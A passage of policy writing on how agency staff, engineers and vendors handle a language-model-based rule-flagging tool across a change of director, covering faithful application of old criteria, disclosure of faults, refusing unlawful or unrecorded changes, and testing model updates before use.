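Staff work for an office, not for the person who currently runs it. While the old director is in charge, they should apply the old criteria faithfully, even if everyone expects the next director to drop them. An analyst who starts protecting safety rules in November because of an election result has changed the policy before anybody with authority has decided to. After the handover, staff owe the old director an accurate record of what the agency did and why, but not a continuation of the policy, and they shouldn't preserve it by leaving it in a prompt that the new director is unlikely to read.

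The new director is entitled to a list of every tool in use, with its policy criteria, pending cases and known faults. Staff should volunteer the awkward parts, such as a threshold that nobody can explain. If they disagree with a lawful instruction, they should say why and then carry it out. Even a director who wants to hear only that the tool works is much better off learning about the 400 aides from staff in the first week than from a newspaper.

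If a director tells an engineer to remove an outcome that the law requires the agency to consider, the engineer should ask for the instruction in writing, take it to the agency's lawyers, and refuse to make the change if the lawyers can't find a legal basis for it. The engineer should respond the same way to a request to make a change without recording it, even if the change itself would be lawful.

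A vendor should accept changes to the criteria only from the official named in its contract with the agency, even if someone on the new governor's staff calls to request them. It should also give the agency the old versions on request, without charge, so that the new director can see what the previous one bought.

A vendor can change which rules a tool flags without meaning to and without the agency noticing. If the vendor replaces the tool's language model with a newer one, the new model may apply "burdensome" more broadly and flag different rules, even though the prompt is the same. The contract should require notice before any model update and give the agency time to run its 50 invented cases on both models. If the two models' results differ more than repeated runs of the old model do, the new model should not sort real cases until a named official approves it.
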